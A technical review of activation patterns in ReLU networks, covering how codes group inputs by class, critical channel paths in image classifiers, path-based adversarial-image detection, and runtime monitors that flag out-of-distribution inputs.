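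*Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, the second network reached 67.09% accuracy with bits from an untrained network and 79.68% with bits from a trained one. An ordinary network that learned its bits and weights together reached 80.32%, so the trained bits closed about 95% of the gap between random bits and ordinary training. Accuracy with random bits was still far above the 10% expected by chance, so most of the second network's accuracy did not require a trained code.

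Lakshminarayanan and Singh also showed that the similarity of two inputs in such a network is their inner product multiplied by a quantity proportional to the number of paths through the network on which every neuron is on for both. This magnifies small differences between the inputs' codes. If two inputs share 80% of their active neurons in each of five layers, they share about 33% of their active paths (0.8 to the fifth power). At 60% per layer, they share only 8%. Inputs of the same class could therefore be much more similar by this measure than their Hamming distance suggests.

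### Boundaries between images of different classes

A trained network might also place more of its boundaries between classes than within them. Black, Sharkey and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). For pairs of images, they recorded the values at a chosen layer and the code of all neurons from that layer to the output. They divided the Hamming distance between the two codes by the Euclidean distance between the two sets of values. The result estimates the number of boundaries per unit of distance, so pairs from different classes do not score higher merely because they are further apart.

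In the trained network, but not in an untrained one, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but highly significant (p = 3.8 × 10^−46), and it grew in layers closer to the output.

However, dividing by Euclidean distance only partly removes the effect of geometry. For vectors of equal length, the Hamming distance produced by random boundaries grows with the angle between the vectors, while Euclidean distance grows more slowly at large angles. So even if every boundary is random, the density is about 6% higher for pairs 90 degrees apart than for pairs 60 degrees apart. Training the earlier layers could create a small difference of this kind by increasing the angles between classes.

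The comparison with the untrained network does not rule this out, because that network's earlier layers were random too. Different inputs also converged on the same output in the untrained network, a defect that Black and colleagues mention but did not investigate. A better control would keep the trained earlier layers and randomise only the layers that produce the code.

### When codes settle during training

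If training organises the codes, it seems to do so early. Srivastava and colleagues recorded how often neurons switched on or off for the same MNIST image from one pass through the training data to the next. The average neuron switched for about 20% of images at first, and for fewer than 5% after about three passes.

In *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021) tracked convolutional networks during training on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier layers generally settled first. In one network without skip connections, the largest number of distinct codes in any layer fell from 22 million to about three million after a single training step, then grew slowly. A similar early drop could explain why He and colleagues found almost no sharing of codes before training, yet saw sharing decline as training went on.

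Hartmann and colleagues found that some layers in networks with skip connections kept some of their initial codes throughout training. A trained network's code may therefore be partly random.

In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) compared how quickly codes and weights settled in 18 combinations of network and data set. After each training step, they measured the average change in the weights and the fraction of code bits that flipped on a fixed set of inputs. They rescaled each series to its own range, then divided the average of the weight series by the average of the code series. A ratio above 1 means that code changes died away sooner than weight changes, each relative to its own peak. The ratio was above 1 in 17 of the 18 cases, with a mean of 3.85 and a median of about 2.7.

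The language model GPT-2 had the largest ratio, 12, but part of that reflects weights that did not settle rather than codes that settled early. GPT-2's rescaled weight changes averaged 0.97 out of 1, so its weights hardly slowed down during the run.

The one exception was a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with a ratio of 0.71. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) also found bits that kept switching late in training, in a network trained on a two-class version of MNIST. These results are compatible with the others, since a small fraction of bits can keep flipping after most have settled. But the same image may have different codes at two late stages of training.

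### Groups that nobody labelled

A network trained to tell ten digits apart has to make them separable by its last layer, so it is not very surprising that its codes separate them too. It would be more informative to find codes that group inputs by a concept not used as a training label. Such groups would need a separate comparison with random networks, because the raw data may already contain them.

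*Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) reports some groups of this kind in an ImageNet classifier with binary neurons. One neuron separated animals from man-made objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. The network was trained on 1,000 narrower classes, without "animal" as a label. These groups are unions of trained classes, though, so separating them could have helped the network predict the labels. The examples were also selected from a layer of 4,096 neurons, and the paper shows other neurons with no obvious meaning.

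In *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, Picchiotti and Gori (2021) grouped inputs that had the same whole code and used the coefficients of each group's affine function to judge how much each feature matters. They applied this method to a small data set of Titanic passengers. The method becomes less useful when nearly every input has its own code, because each explanation then covers a single input.

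In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) merge similar codes. They first train a "student" network with one hidden layer of 256 or 512 ReLU neurons to imitate a deeper network. They cluster the student's codes into a chosen number of groups, called regimes, and fit a separate linear model in each. They use ten regimes for MNIST and twenty for CIFAR-10.

Merging codes can reduce accuracy. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the student had a root mean squared error of 90 bicycles, compared with 142 for the linear models in 50 regimes. But on MNIST, the merged version nearly matched the original network.

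The regimes often do not match the trained classes. One MNIST regime contained strongly slanted 1s and another thin, upright ones. In CIFAR-10, one regime contained close-ups of dogs facing the camera, another contained side views, and a third grouped white dogs on blue backgrounds with blue trucks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the linear models with a vote based on how common each class was in a regime, performance fell on all six data sets, so the regimes alone did not determine the answer.

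In some of the deep networks that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, ten K-means clusters matched the ten digits almost perfectly. Depth may explain the difference, since the student has only one hidden layer after its feature extractor, and codes from early layers group poorly by class. Slant, pose and colour are also visible in the pixels, so a random layer might produce similar regimes, but Cheng and colleagues do not report that comparison. They found that a linear classifier could predict an image's regime very accurately from the inputs to the hidden layer, which suggests that the regimes follow fairly simple divisions already present in those inputs.

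Language models learn only to predict text, so they provide a test further removed from class labels. Black and colleagues clustered GPT-2 small's codes for individual words and word fragments by Hamming distance. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https". Later layers had clusters for decimal points, references to figures and tables in scientific papers, and different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers named these clusters by reading examples and did not repeat the clustering on an untrained model.

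An untrained model could probably reproduce some of these clusters. It gives every decimal point the same starting vector, so decimal points would tend to have similar codes even with random weights. Different words for patients start from unrelated random vectors, so their cluster is much harder to explain without training.

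## Finding the channels that matter for a class in convolutional networks

An activation code does not show which of the active neurons affect the output. An active neuron gets a 1 whether it responds to grass in the background or to a dog's muzzle. Some researchers therefore look for the part of a convolutional network that a prediction depends on, which they call a path. If images of a class shared a path, and the network could not recognise the class without it, that would be better evidence of meaning than similar codes. Most path studies show only that a small set of channels is enough to reproduce an output.

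### Fitting a gate to every channel

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, multiply each channel of a trained network by a number called a gate. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger gate amplifies it. VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, needs 4,224 gates. For a single image, an algorithm searches for mostly zero gates that preserve the network's prediction. The channels with nonzero gates form the image's critical data routing path. They call the procedure distillation-guided routing, after distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's outputs.

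The algorithm minimises

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σₖ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0,

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to class i, qᵢ is the probability from the gated network, and λₖ is the gate on channel k. The first term, the cross-entropy, grows as the gated network's output moves away from the original. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for each gate in proportion to its size and so pushes unhelpful gates to zero. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05. The image's true label does not appear, so if the network misclassifies the image, the gates preserve the mistake.

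The steps are:

1. Run the image through the original network and record the class probabilities.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Adjust the gates 30 times by gradient descent (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9), keeping each between 0 and 10.
4. Of the steps at which the top class matched the original, keep the gates with the lowest loss. If there were none, set all gates back to 1.

Wang and colleagues join the gates of all layers into a path vector, with one number per channel. A threshold would turn the vector into a string of bits, but they keep the numbers so they can also rank the channels by importance.

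An activation code records what the network did in a single forward pass, whereas the gates in a path vector come from a separate optimisation for each image and record which channels would have been enough to keep the top class. The gates also depend on the optimiser's settings. With the settings above, a gate that has no effect on the output starts at 1 and reaches 0 only at the 29th of the 30 steps, but it would reach 0 at the seventh if it started at 0.1. The penalty also dominates the loss. It starts at 0.05 × 4,224, or about 211, while the cross-entropy would be only 6.9 if the gated network gave all 1,000 classes equal probability. In practice, of the gate settings it tries that keep the top class, the algorithm picks roughly the one with the smallest total.

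### Removing the critical channels

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The paths contained 13.5% of VGG-16's channels on average, or about 570. In the supplement, they report 12.0% for ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, and 22.4% for the older AlexNet. The selection rule guarantees that the gated VGG-16 is exactly as accurate as the original, so a fairer measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring. It fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

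A simpler method, which deleted the least active channels until the prediction changed, had to keep 88.8% of the channels. The comparison favours the gates because, unlike deletion, they can amplify the remaining channels up to tenfold.

The researchers then switched off critical channels in the original network, starting with those that had the largest gates. Switching off the top 1%, or five or six channels per image, reduced accuracy by 33.84 percentage points. Switching off all the critical channels reduced it almost to zero. So the largest gates identify channels that the prediction depends on.

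This result does not show that the channels are specific to a class, since they might carry information that every class needs. Wang and colleagues do not report how removing one class's critical channels affects images of other classes. They also do not compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number of active channels at random, and losing any 570 channels might be enough to ruin a network.

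### Do paths group images by class?

To test whether images of a class have similar paths, Wang and colleagues clustered the gates of each layer separately and compared the clusters with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used three scores that equal 1 for a perfect match: homogeneity (each cluster contains only one class), completeness (each class falls in one cluster) and V-measure, which combines the two. All three rose from the first layers to the last, within a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

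These scores are not corrected for chance, which matters with so many classes. With the 50,000 images in 1,000 clusters of equal size, random assignment would already give a homogeneity of about 0.44, because a cluster of 50 images can contain at most 50 of the 1,000 classes. The paper does not give the number of clusters, but the gates of the earliest layers may group images barely better than chance. The increase in the scores with depth is more informative, and it agrees with the findings on activation codes.

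The method is also partly circular, because the optimisation fits the gates to preserve the network's prediction, so the gates contain information about that prediction. Suppose the last hidden layer had random features and only the output weights were trained. Preserving the answer "cat" would still favour the channels with large weights to the "cat" output, so images classified as cats would have similar gates in that layer even though no channel had learned to detect cats. An activation code does not have this problem, because it is not fitted to the output.

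This objection applies less to groupings within a class. Among photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster of paths contained side views and another contained anglers holding their catch. Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare such groups with groups based on the network's final pooled activations, for 100 classes. The workers found the path-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons and the pooled-activation groups more consistent in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest. The predicted class cannot explain much of this preference, since every image in a comparison came from the same class. But the groups seem to reflect pose and layout, so, like the regimes of Cheng and colleagues, they may depend little on training.

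### Paths of adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel. In early layers, the gates for the altered image resembled those for the original photograph, but in later layers they became more like those for real car wheels. This mismatch between early and late gates suggests a way to detect adversarial images.

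The researchers trained standard classifiers to tell the path vectors of clean images from those of adversarial ones. The training sets had 1, 5 or 10 images per class, each with an adversarial copy. AUROC was between 87.9% and 91.9% on VGG-16, compared with 84.7% for an earlier detector based on inconsistent features. It was higher on ResNet-50 (91.2% to 93.5%) but much lower on AlexNet (72.2% to 78.5%). A larger test on VGG-16, with 50,000 clean images each for training and testing, gave 90.8% to 92.9%.

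These figures are for a fairly easy case. The classifiers trained on the same type of attack they faced in the test, and each attack aimed at a randomly chosen class, which is usually very different from the true one. When the target was "tiger cat" instead of "car wheel", the tabby's adversarial path was almost indistinguishable from the original. Wang and colleagues left out attacks without a chosen target because those usually end in a similar class.

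### Paths through neurons that were off

A path that preserves the network's output may not reflect how the network produced it. Removing a neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were off.

For example, suppose neuron A outputs 1. In the next layer, neuron C computes ReLU(A) and neuron D computes ReLU(1 − 2A), so C outputs 1 and D is off. The network's output is C + D, which is 1. If we remove A, C falls to 0, but D rises to 1 and the output is still 1. The smallest set of neurons that preserves the output is D alone, even though D contributed nothing to the original output.

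In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues designed a greedy algorithm to find paths of this kind. It repeatedly removes the neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the output, but never one that is currently off. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been off in the original network. Because they designed the algorithm to fail, this figure is weak evidence of how often other methods go wrong, but it does prove that a sparse path can preserve the output without containing much of the original computation.

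Distillation-guided routing did much better. When all gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected neurons had been off. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths matched the originally active neurons less closely. One likely reason is that a gate with a low starting value reaches zero within a few steps, before the optimisation has run long enough to show whether the channel is useful.

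Khakzar and colleagues also generated images to maximise the network's output when it was restricted to a path with 2% of its neurons. For a photograph of figs, the paths from greedy pruning and from randomly started gates gave images that looked like noise. Gates that started at 1 were again an exception. They conclude that the paths from these gates still roughly contain the important neurons, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found meaningful patterns. The critique therefore damages the objective more than the published results, whose quality seems to depend partly on the starting value.

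### Choosing neurons by their contribution

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues keep the neurons that contribute most to the output. Their first score, NeuronMCT, estimates how much the output f would change if a neuron's activation a became zero:

c = |a × ∂f/∂a|.

The gradient may change as the activation shrinks, so a second score, NeuronIntGrad, averages the gradient over 50 steps between zero and the neuron's actual activation a, then multiplies the average by a. A neuron that is off has a = 0 and scores zero on both, so it cannot enter the path until every contributing neuron has been chosen. Neither method requires fitting anything to the image.

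This choice lets Khakzar and colleagues prove a theorem about local linearity. They replace every neuron outside the path with a constant equal to its value for the image. The neurons in the path are all on, so a small enough change to the image cannot switch any of them off. The modified network is therefore affine within a ball around the image. The ball's radius is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ among the path's neurons, where ∇z is the gradient of the pre-activation z with respect to the image.

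The theorem gives no minimum radius, and a full ReLU network has the same property around any input that is not exactly on a boundary. The theorem does justify using the modified network's gradient as a map of which pixels matter, a method that Khakzar and colleagues call pathway gradient.

They checked these maps in three ways. First, they replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random values, layer by layer from the last to the first. The maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Some other popular methods give almost the same map for a random network. Second, they deleted the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed. Third, they deleted the most important pixels, retrained the network on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. Lower scores are better in both of these tests:

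| Method | Least important pixels deleted, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

The pathway maps were far better than maps computed directly on pixels. But GradCAM did about as well as the pathway maps, even though it takes a weighted sum of a late layer's channels and does not select a path. The tests are therefore good evidence that the pathway maps highlight useful pixels, but weaker evidence that a sparse path is the right basis for an explanation.

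### Tracing a path without fitting gates

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, also avoid fitting gates. They start at the output neuron for the predicted class and work backwards. At each neuron they rank the incoming connections by contribution (weight times input), and keep the fewest whose contributions add up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's value. If a neuron's value is 10 and its connections contribute 6, 3, 2 and −1, then θ = 0.5 keeps only the first, and θ = 0.8 keeps the first two. They repeat this for every neuron reached and call the result the image's effective path. Because the path follows actual activity, it cannot pass through neurons that were off.

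A class path is the union of the effective paths of the class's training images. If an image's path has little in common with the class path of its predicted class, the image may be adversarial. Qiu and colleagues report that their detector is more accurate and more broadly applicable than the earlier path-based detector.

The paths of different classes had an overlap of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical, so classes share much of the network. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) describes class paths as almost exclusive. The two findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues selected neurons in high layers, which are likely to be the most specialised. Classes may share edge and texture detectors and diverge only in later layers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that classes with related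 meanings also relied on similar neurons in a different type of image network.

Some later methods define a path without altering the network to test whether the output depends on it. *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022), for example, clusters the activations of each layer and records which cluster an image falls into at each one. On MNIST, just four such sequences covered 97.3% of the zeros, each corresponding to a style of handwriting.

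Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, trace the influence of single pixels through VGG-16, using the on/off bits as switches that block or pass each route. They found that the largest pathways were more consistent within a class than between classes. However, they restricted the pathways to channels already identified as important for classification, which could by itself produce some of that consistency.

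### Class-specific computation or a sufficient set of channels?

A path that preserves a prediction may be only one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks and found several different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits can also perform the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Large image classifiers probably have many sufficient paths too, in which case the path found depends partly on the algorithm used.

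*Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) finds one path for a whole class, which reduces the dependence on a single image. But accuracy on that class's images is still a poor test of a subnetwork, because one that labelled every image "cat" would get every cat right. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports ImageNet circuits 52% smaller and 14% more accurate than those of a baseline method, with accuracy that matched or exceeded the full network's. A circuit that recognises a class better than the full network may be useful, but it doesn't faithfully reproduce what the network does.

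A stronger test is to remove a class's channels and check whether the network still recognizes other classes. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) did this with ResNet-50 in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They measured each channel's contribution to the top output and trained an autoencoder, without class labels, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they removed the most heavily weighted channels in the group most correlated with that class. They then measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random.

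For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all classes, disabling a class required removing fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. The method was much more effective at the network's seventh block than at its sixth.

This is good evidence that some channels in the later layers matter much more for certain classes than for others. It does not show that these channels work only for one class, or that the network uses the same channels for every image of a class. In the reverse experiment, keeping only the selected channels produced networks that classified only the target class accurately. That result is less informative, again because a network that always predicted the target class would achieve it.

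Ranking neurons by contribution can also hide part of the computation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-layer neuron in a small MNIST network that was active for images of 3s but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3". Many of the neuron's 16,384 routes through the next two layers had strong effects, but the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out. A method that keeps the neurons with the largest net contributions would leave this one out, even though blocking only its negative routes would change the network's output.

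## Flagging an input whose code was never seen in training

A classifier assigns one of its classes to any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. A simple check is to store the activation codes of the training images and raise a warning when a new input's code is not among them. In a wide layer, nearly every image has its own code, so requiring an exact match would raise a warning for almost every new input. Practical monitors therefore accept codes that are close to a stored one, and some also record more than one bit per neuron.

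### A set of accepted codes for each class

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor of this kind for automated driving, where a camera system might, for example, label a scooter as a car. It works as follows:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and record the code of one layer close to the output.
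2. Discard the images that the network misclassifies, and group the remaining codes by class.
3. Add to each group every code within Hamming distance γ of a code already there. Cheng and colleagues call the result the class's γ-comfort zone.
4. In operation, look up each new input's code in the comfort zone of the predicted class, and raise a warning if it is absent.

Suppose a class has only one recorded code, 001. Freeing the first bit gives −01, where the dash stands for either value, and so covers 001 and 101. Freeing the second bit adds 011, and freeing the third adds 000. The zone for γ = 1 is therefore {001, 101, 011, 000}. Repeating the step for γ = 2 adds 111, 100 and 010, so only 110 would trigger a warning.

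Two rounds of expanding the zone nearly disable a three-neuron monitor, but in wider layers a much larger share of codes stays outside the zone. In a layer of 40 neurons, each code has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2. With about 6,000 training images per digit, each digit's zone for γ = 2 contains at most about five million of the 1.1 trillion possible codes.

To avoid listing millions of codes, Cheng and colleagues store each zone as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart that tests the bits in a fixed order and merges identical branches. A bit that can be either 0 or 1 needs no test, so the pattern 1−−0, which stands for four codes, takes only two tests. A lookup needs at most one test per monitored neuron, however many codes are in the zone.

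BDDs have a practical limit of around 200 variables, and many layers are wider than that. Cheng and colleagues therefore monitor only some of a wide layer's neurons and let the others take any value. They pick the neurons with the largest |∂n_c/∂n_i|, where n_i is the neuron's output and n_c is the network's output for class c. In the layer just before the output, this derivative is usually the weight connecting the neuron to the class. The rule favours neurons that could change the decision, but the monitor will miss an input whose pattern is unusual only in the unmonitored neurons.

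### Fewer false alarms, fewer errors caught

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. They monitored its last hidden layer, which had 40 neurons. Multiplying the share of images flagged by the share of those that were errors, then dividing by 1.19%, gives the proportion of all errors that the monitor caught:

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors caught |
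|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network makes 119 errors per 10,000 images. Of those 10,000 images, the monitor flags 766 with γ = 0, including 82 errors, and 60 with γ = 2, including 19 errors. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that with γ = 2 the monitor gives no warning for 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its warnings are for real errors. However, it misses 100 of the 119 errors at that setting.

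Raising γ from 0 to 1 removes 565 warnings, but 38 of those (6.7%) were for images the network misclassified. That is more than five times the network's overall error rate. The best γ therefore depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

The trade-off looked better on a set of German traffic signs, where the monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of a layer's 84 neurons. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 32.92% to 4.58% and raised the share of errors among flagged images from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages fit a set of 240 images, with eight errors among 79 flagged images at γ = 0 and six among 11 at γ = 3. If those counts are right, raising γ removed 66 false alarms and missed only two more errors, but eight errors are too few to support a general conclusion.

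In both tests, the new images came from the same data set as the training images, so the results measure how well an unfamiliar code predicts an error, not how well the monitor detects unfamiliar kinds of image. Cheng and colleagues also did not try the monitor on a layer with random weights, which would give unusual codes to images at unusual angles.

### What the "sure guarantee" covers

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that any pattern their monitor reports as unseen was not in the training data. They contrast this with statistical detectors, whose guarantees are only probabilistic and may fail when real-world data differ from the test set. They argue that the sure guarantee should make the monitor easier to certify for safety.

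The guarantee holds because the comfort zone contains every code that the definition requires. A warning means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a code within distance γ of the input's code on the monitored neurons. The network may still have classified the input correctly, as it did for 68% of warnings with γ = 2 on MNIST. The input's code may also have occurred in training, on a misclassified image or an image of another class.

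We can conclude even less from the absence of a flag. In the three-neuron network described at the start, the inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (8, 6) both have the code 111, so a monitor built from the first would accept the second.

*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool for predicting errors directly. It extracts rules about neuron activations, some typical of correct classifications and others of incorrect ones, then counts how many of each kind a new input satisfies across several layers. The larger count determines whether the tool predicts a correct or incorrect classification, and a tie gives "uncertain". This prediction is closer to what a user wants to know, but it comes with no guarantee.

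### Distance to the nearest training code

*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no lookup with a score and combines several layers. For a convolutional layer, the method reduces each channel to its mean or maximum, sets the lowest p% of these values to zero, and sets the remaining positive values to 1. With p = 90, at most about 51 of 512 channels can be on, so a bit records whether a channel was among the most active for that image. This is stricter than being positive, so the result is not quite an activation code in the usual sense.

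Olber and colleagues keep a separate search structure, such as a ball tree, for each layer and class. Storing the codes this way avoids the limit on BDD variables. A new image's score at a layer is the Hamming distance from its code to the nearest stored code of the predicted class. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain that the codes can be stored in a plain array on a graphics processor, which compares the new code with all of them in parallel and counts the differing bits.

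One way to combine the layers is to scale each layer's distance and a threshold, subtract the scaled threshold from the scaled distance, and add up the results. The other is to take a majority vote among an odd number of layers.

Choosing the layers is difficult because no single layer or setting works best for every kind of unfamiliar image. In the paper's supplement, Olber and colleagues report results for the fifth layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With p = 30, the codes separated clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. With p = 90, the figures were 64% and 79%. They therefore run a grid search over layers, pooling types and values of p, and keep the configurations that best detect a validation set of OOD images. Raising the number of voting layers from three to nine improved accuracy from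 79.6% to 83.3% on VGG-16 but made almost no difference on ResNet-50.

A detector tuned on one kind of OOD image may fail on another. To test for this, Olber and colleagues trained the classifier on one data set, tuned the detector on a second and tested it on a third. They averaged the results over 308 combinations of data sets. On VGG-16, their method's AUROC was 91.4%, compared with 88.4% for the next best method, which uses the Mahalanobis distance (the distance to a class's average features, adjusted for their spread). On ResNet-50, their method beat the second-best, ODIN, which uses the network's output probabilities, by less than 0.1 percentage points.

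The averages hide large differences between training sets. The VGG-16 results below include a nearest-neighbour method that does not use the classifier at all:

| Training set | Codes | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Nearest neighbour without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 99.99% | 98.08% | 99.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.36% | 98.63% | 88.83% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 88.72% | 91.52% | 82.26% |
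| CIFAR-100 | 77.20% | 68.16% | 78.41% | 78.13% |
| STL-10 | 95.20% | 91.04% | 89.13% | 66.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.89% | 84.34% | 74.94% | 49.21% |

Olber and colleagues acknowledge slightly worse results on some data sets, but on CIFAR-10 their method is eight points worse than ODIN. On the first four training sets, it is within 1.4 points of the method that ignores the classifier. Its advantage comes almost entirely from STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain larger photographs.

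On those two sets, the codes clearly carry information that a direct comparison of images misses. It's less clear that this information comes from training, because pooling would discard a feature's position within the image even in a random convolutional network. None of the 17 methods in the comparison uses codes from an untrained network, so the benchmark can't show whether training is responsible.

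Speed is a more certain advantage. The method took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 217 for the Mahalanobis method, though the simplest detectors took only 2 or 3.

### Are bits enough?

Olber and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why on/off bits should suffice. For a single training image, the gradient of the error E with respect to one of a neuron's incoming weights is

∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂a) × R′(z) × o,

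where a is the neuron's output, z its pre-activation and o the value arriving through that weight. R′(z), the slope of the ReLU, is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A training image can therefore change a neuron's incoming weights only if it switches the neuron on. The image's code thus lists the neurons that could have learned from it at that moment.

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that bits are enough. The gradient also depends on o and ∂E/∂a, so two images with the same code can change the weights by very different amounts. The monitor stores codes from the end of training, when many bits may differ from those that governed the early updates. Even an untrained network's codes separate inputs by angle, though its weights have never been updated.

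### Unknown objects in a scene

An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds in an image, so a useful warning has to apply to a single box. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) adapted their method to this task in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* and called it NAPTRON. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, processes each candidate box separately in fully connected layers, so every box has its own code. RetinaNet and FCOS use convolutional layers instead, so for these detectors NAPTRON takes one bit per channel at the grid position that produced the box. For each class, NAPTRON stores the codes of correct detections in the training images. It scores a new box by the distance from its code to the nearest stored code of the predicted class.

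The rationale for the design is that ReLU networks produce far fewer codes than they theoretically could, which suggests that one could memorise all the familiar ones. But the theoretical number is so large that even a tiny fraction of it can be too many to memorise, so detection probably depends mostly on the distance.

In one test, the three detectors learned 20 classes of object and then processed images containing 80. In the other, they learned four of the ten classes in a set of driving scenes. NAPTRON had the lowest FPR95 in all six combinations of detector and test, and the highest AUROC in three. But its FPR95 was still between 57% and 61% in the first test and between 76% and 87% in the second, so even in the best case it accepted more than half of the unknown objects.

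The choice of layer mattered most. With Faster R-CNN in the first test, AUROC ranged from 71.0% with features from before the detection head to 77.1% with the head's last hidden layer. Using the average distance to all stored codes, rather than the smallest distance, raised AUROC to 76.6% for the features from before the head but hardly changed it for the last layer. Keeping only the most active neurons (p = 90), rather than using plain on/off bits, lowered the last layer's AUROC from 77.1% to 75.0%.

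NAPTRON still stores one bit per neuron, but it adds a separate score for each object, without any change to the detector. Several competing methods require changes to training, and those changes usually made the detectors worse at finding known objects.

### Ignoring bits that a small change could flip

A neuron whose pre-activation is close to zero can switch on or off with a slight change in lighting. A comfort zone with γ = 1 allows one such flip, but it also allows a flip in a neuron whose pre-activation is far from zero. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) lets a bit take either value only if a small change might flip it.

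For each training image, the method considers all changes of up to Δ in each value at a chosen layer, which may be the input itself. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each monitored neuron's value across these changes. If both bounds are above the threshold, the bit is 1. If neither is, the bit is 0. Otherwise, the bit is a dash. For example, with a threshold of zero, bounds of (0.2, 0.9), (−0.1, 0.3) and (−0.8, −0.2) give 1−0, so the monitor accepts both 100 and 110. The BDD stores dashes compactly, as before.

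This also guarantees that the monitor never warns about an input whose values at the chosen layer are all within Δ of those of a single training image. The bounds are conservative, so the monitor may also accept codes that no change of that size could produce. The guarantee prevents some false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor notices novel inputs, since a very large Δ would satisfy it trivially by turning every bit into a dash.

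Cheng tested the method in a laboratory on a network that uses camera images to steer along a race track. The robust monitor reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that would mean an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Its detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but Cheng gives no figures. Some other monitors had no false alarms but were of little use because they rarely raised a warning.

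### Recording a range of values

Cheng also proposes storing two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls into. This keeps some of the information about magnitude that an ordinary code discards. With boundaries at 0, 1 and 5, the pre-activations of (0.8, 0.6) all fall between 0 and 1, which gives the code 01 01 01. Those of (8, 6) are all above 5, which gives 11 11 11, so the monitor can now tell the two inputs apart.

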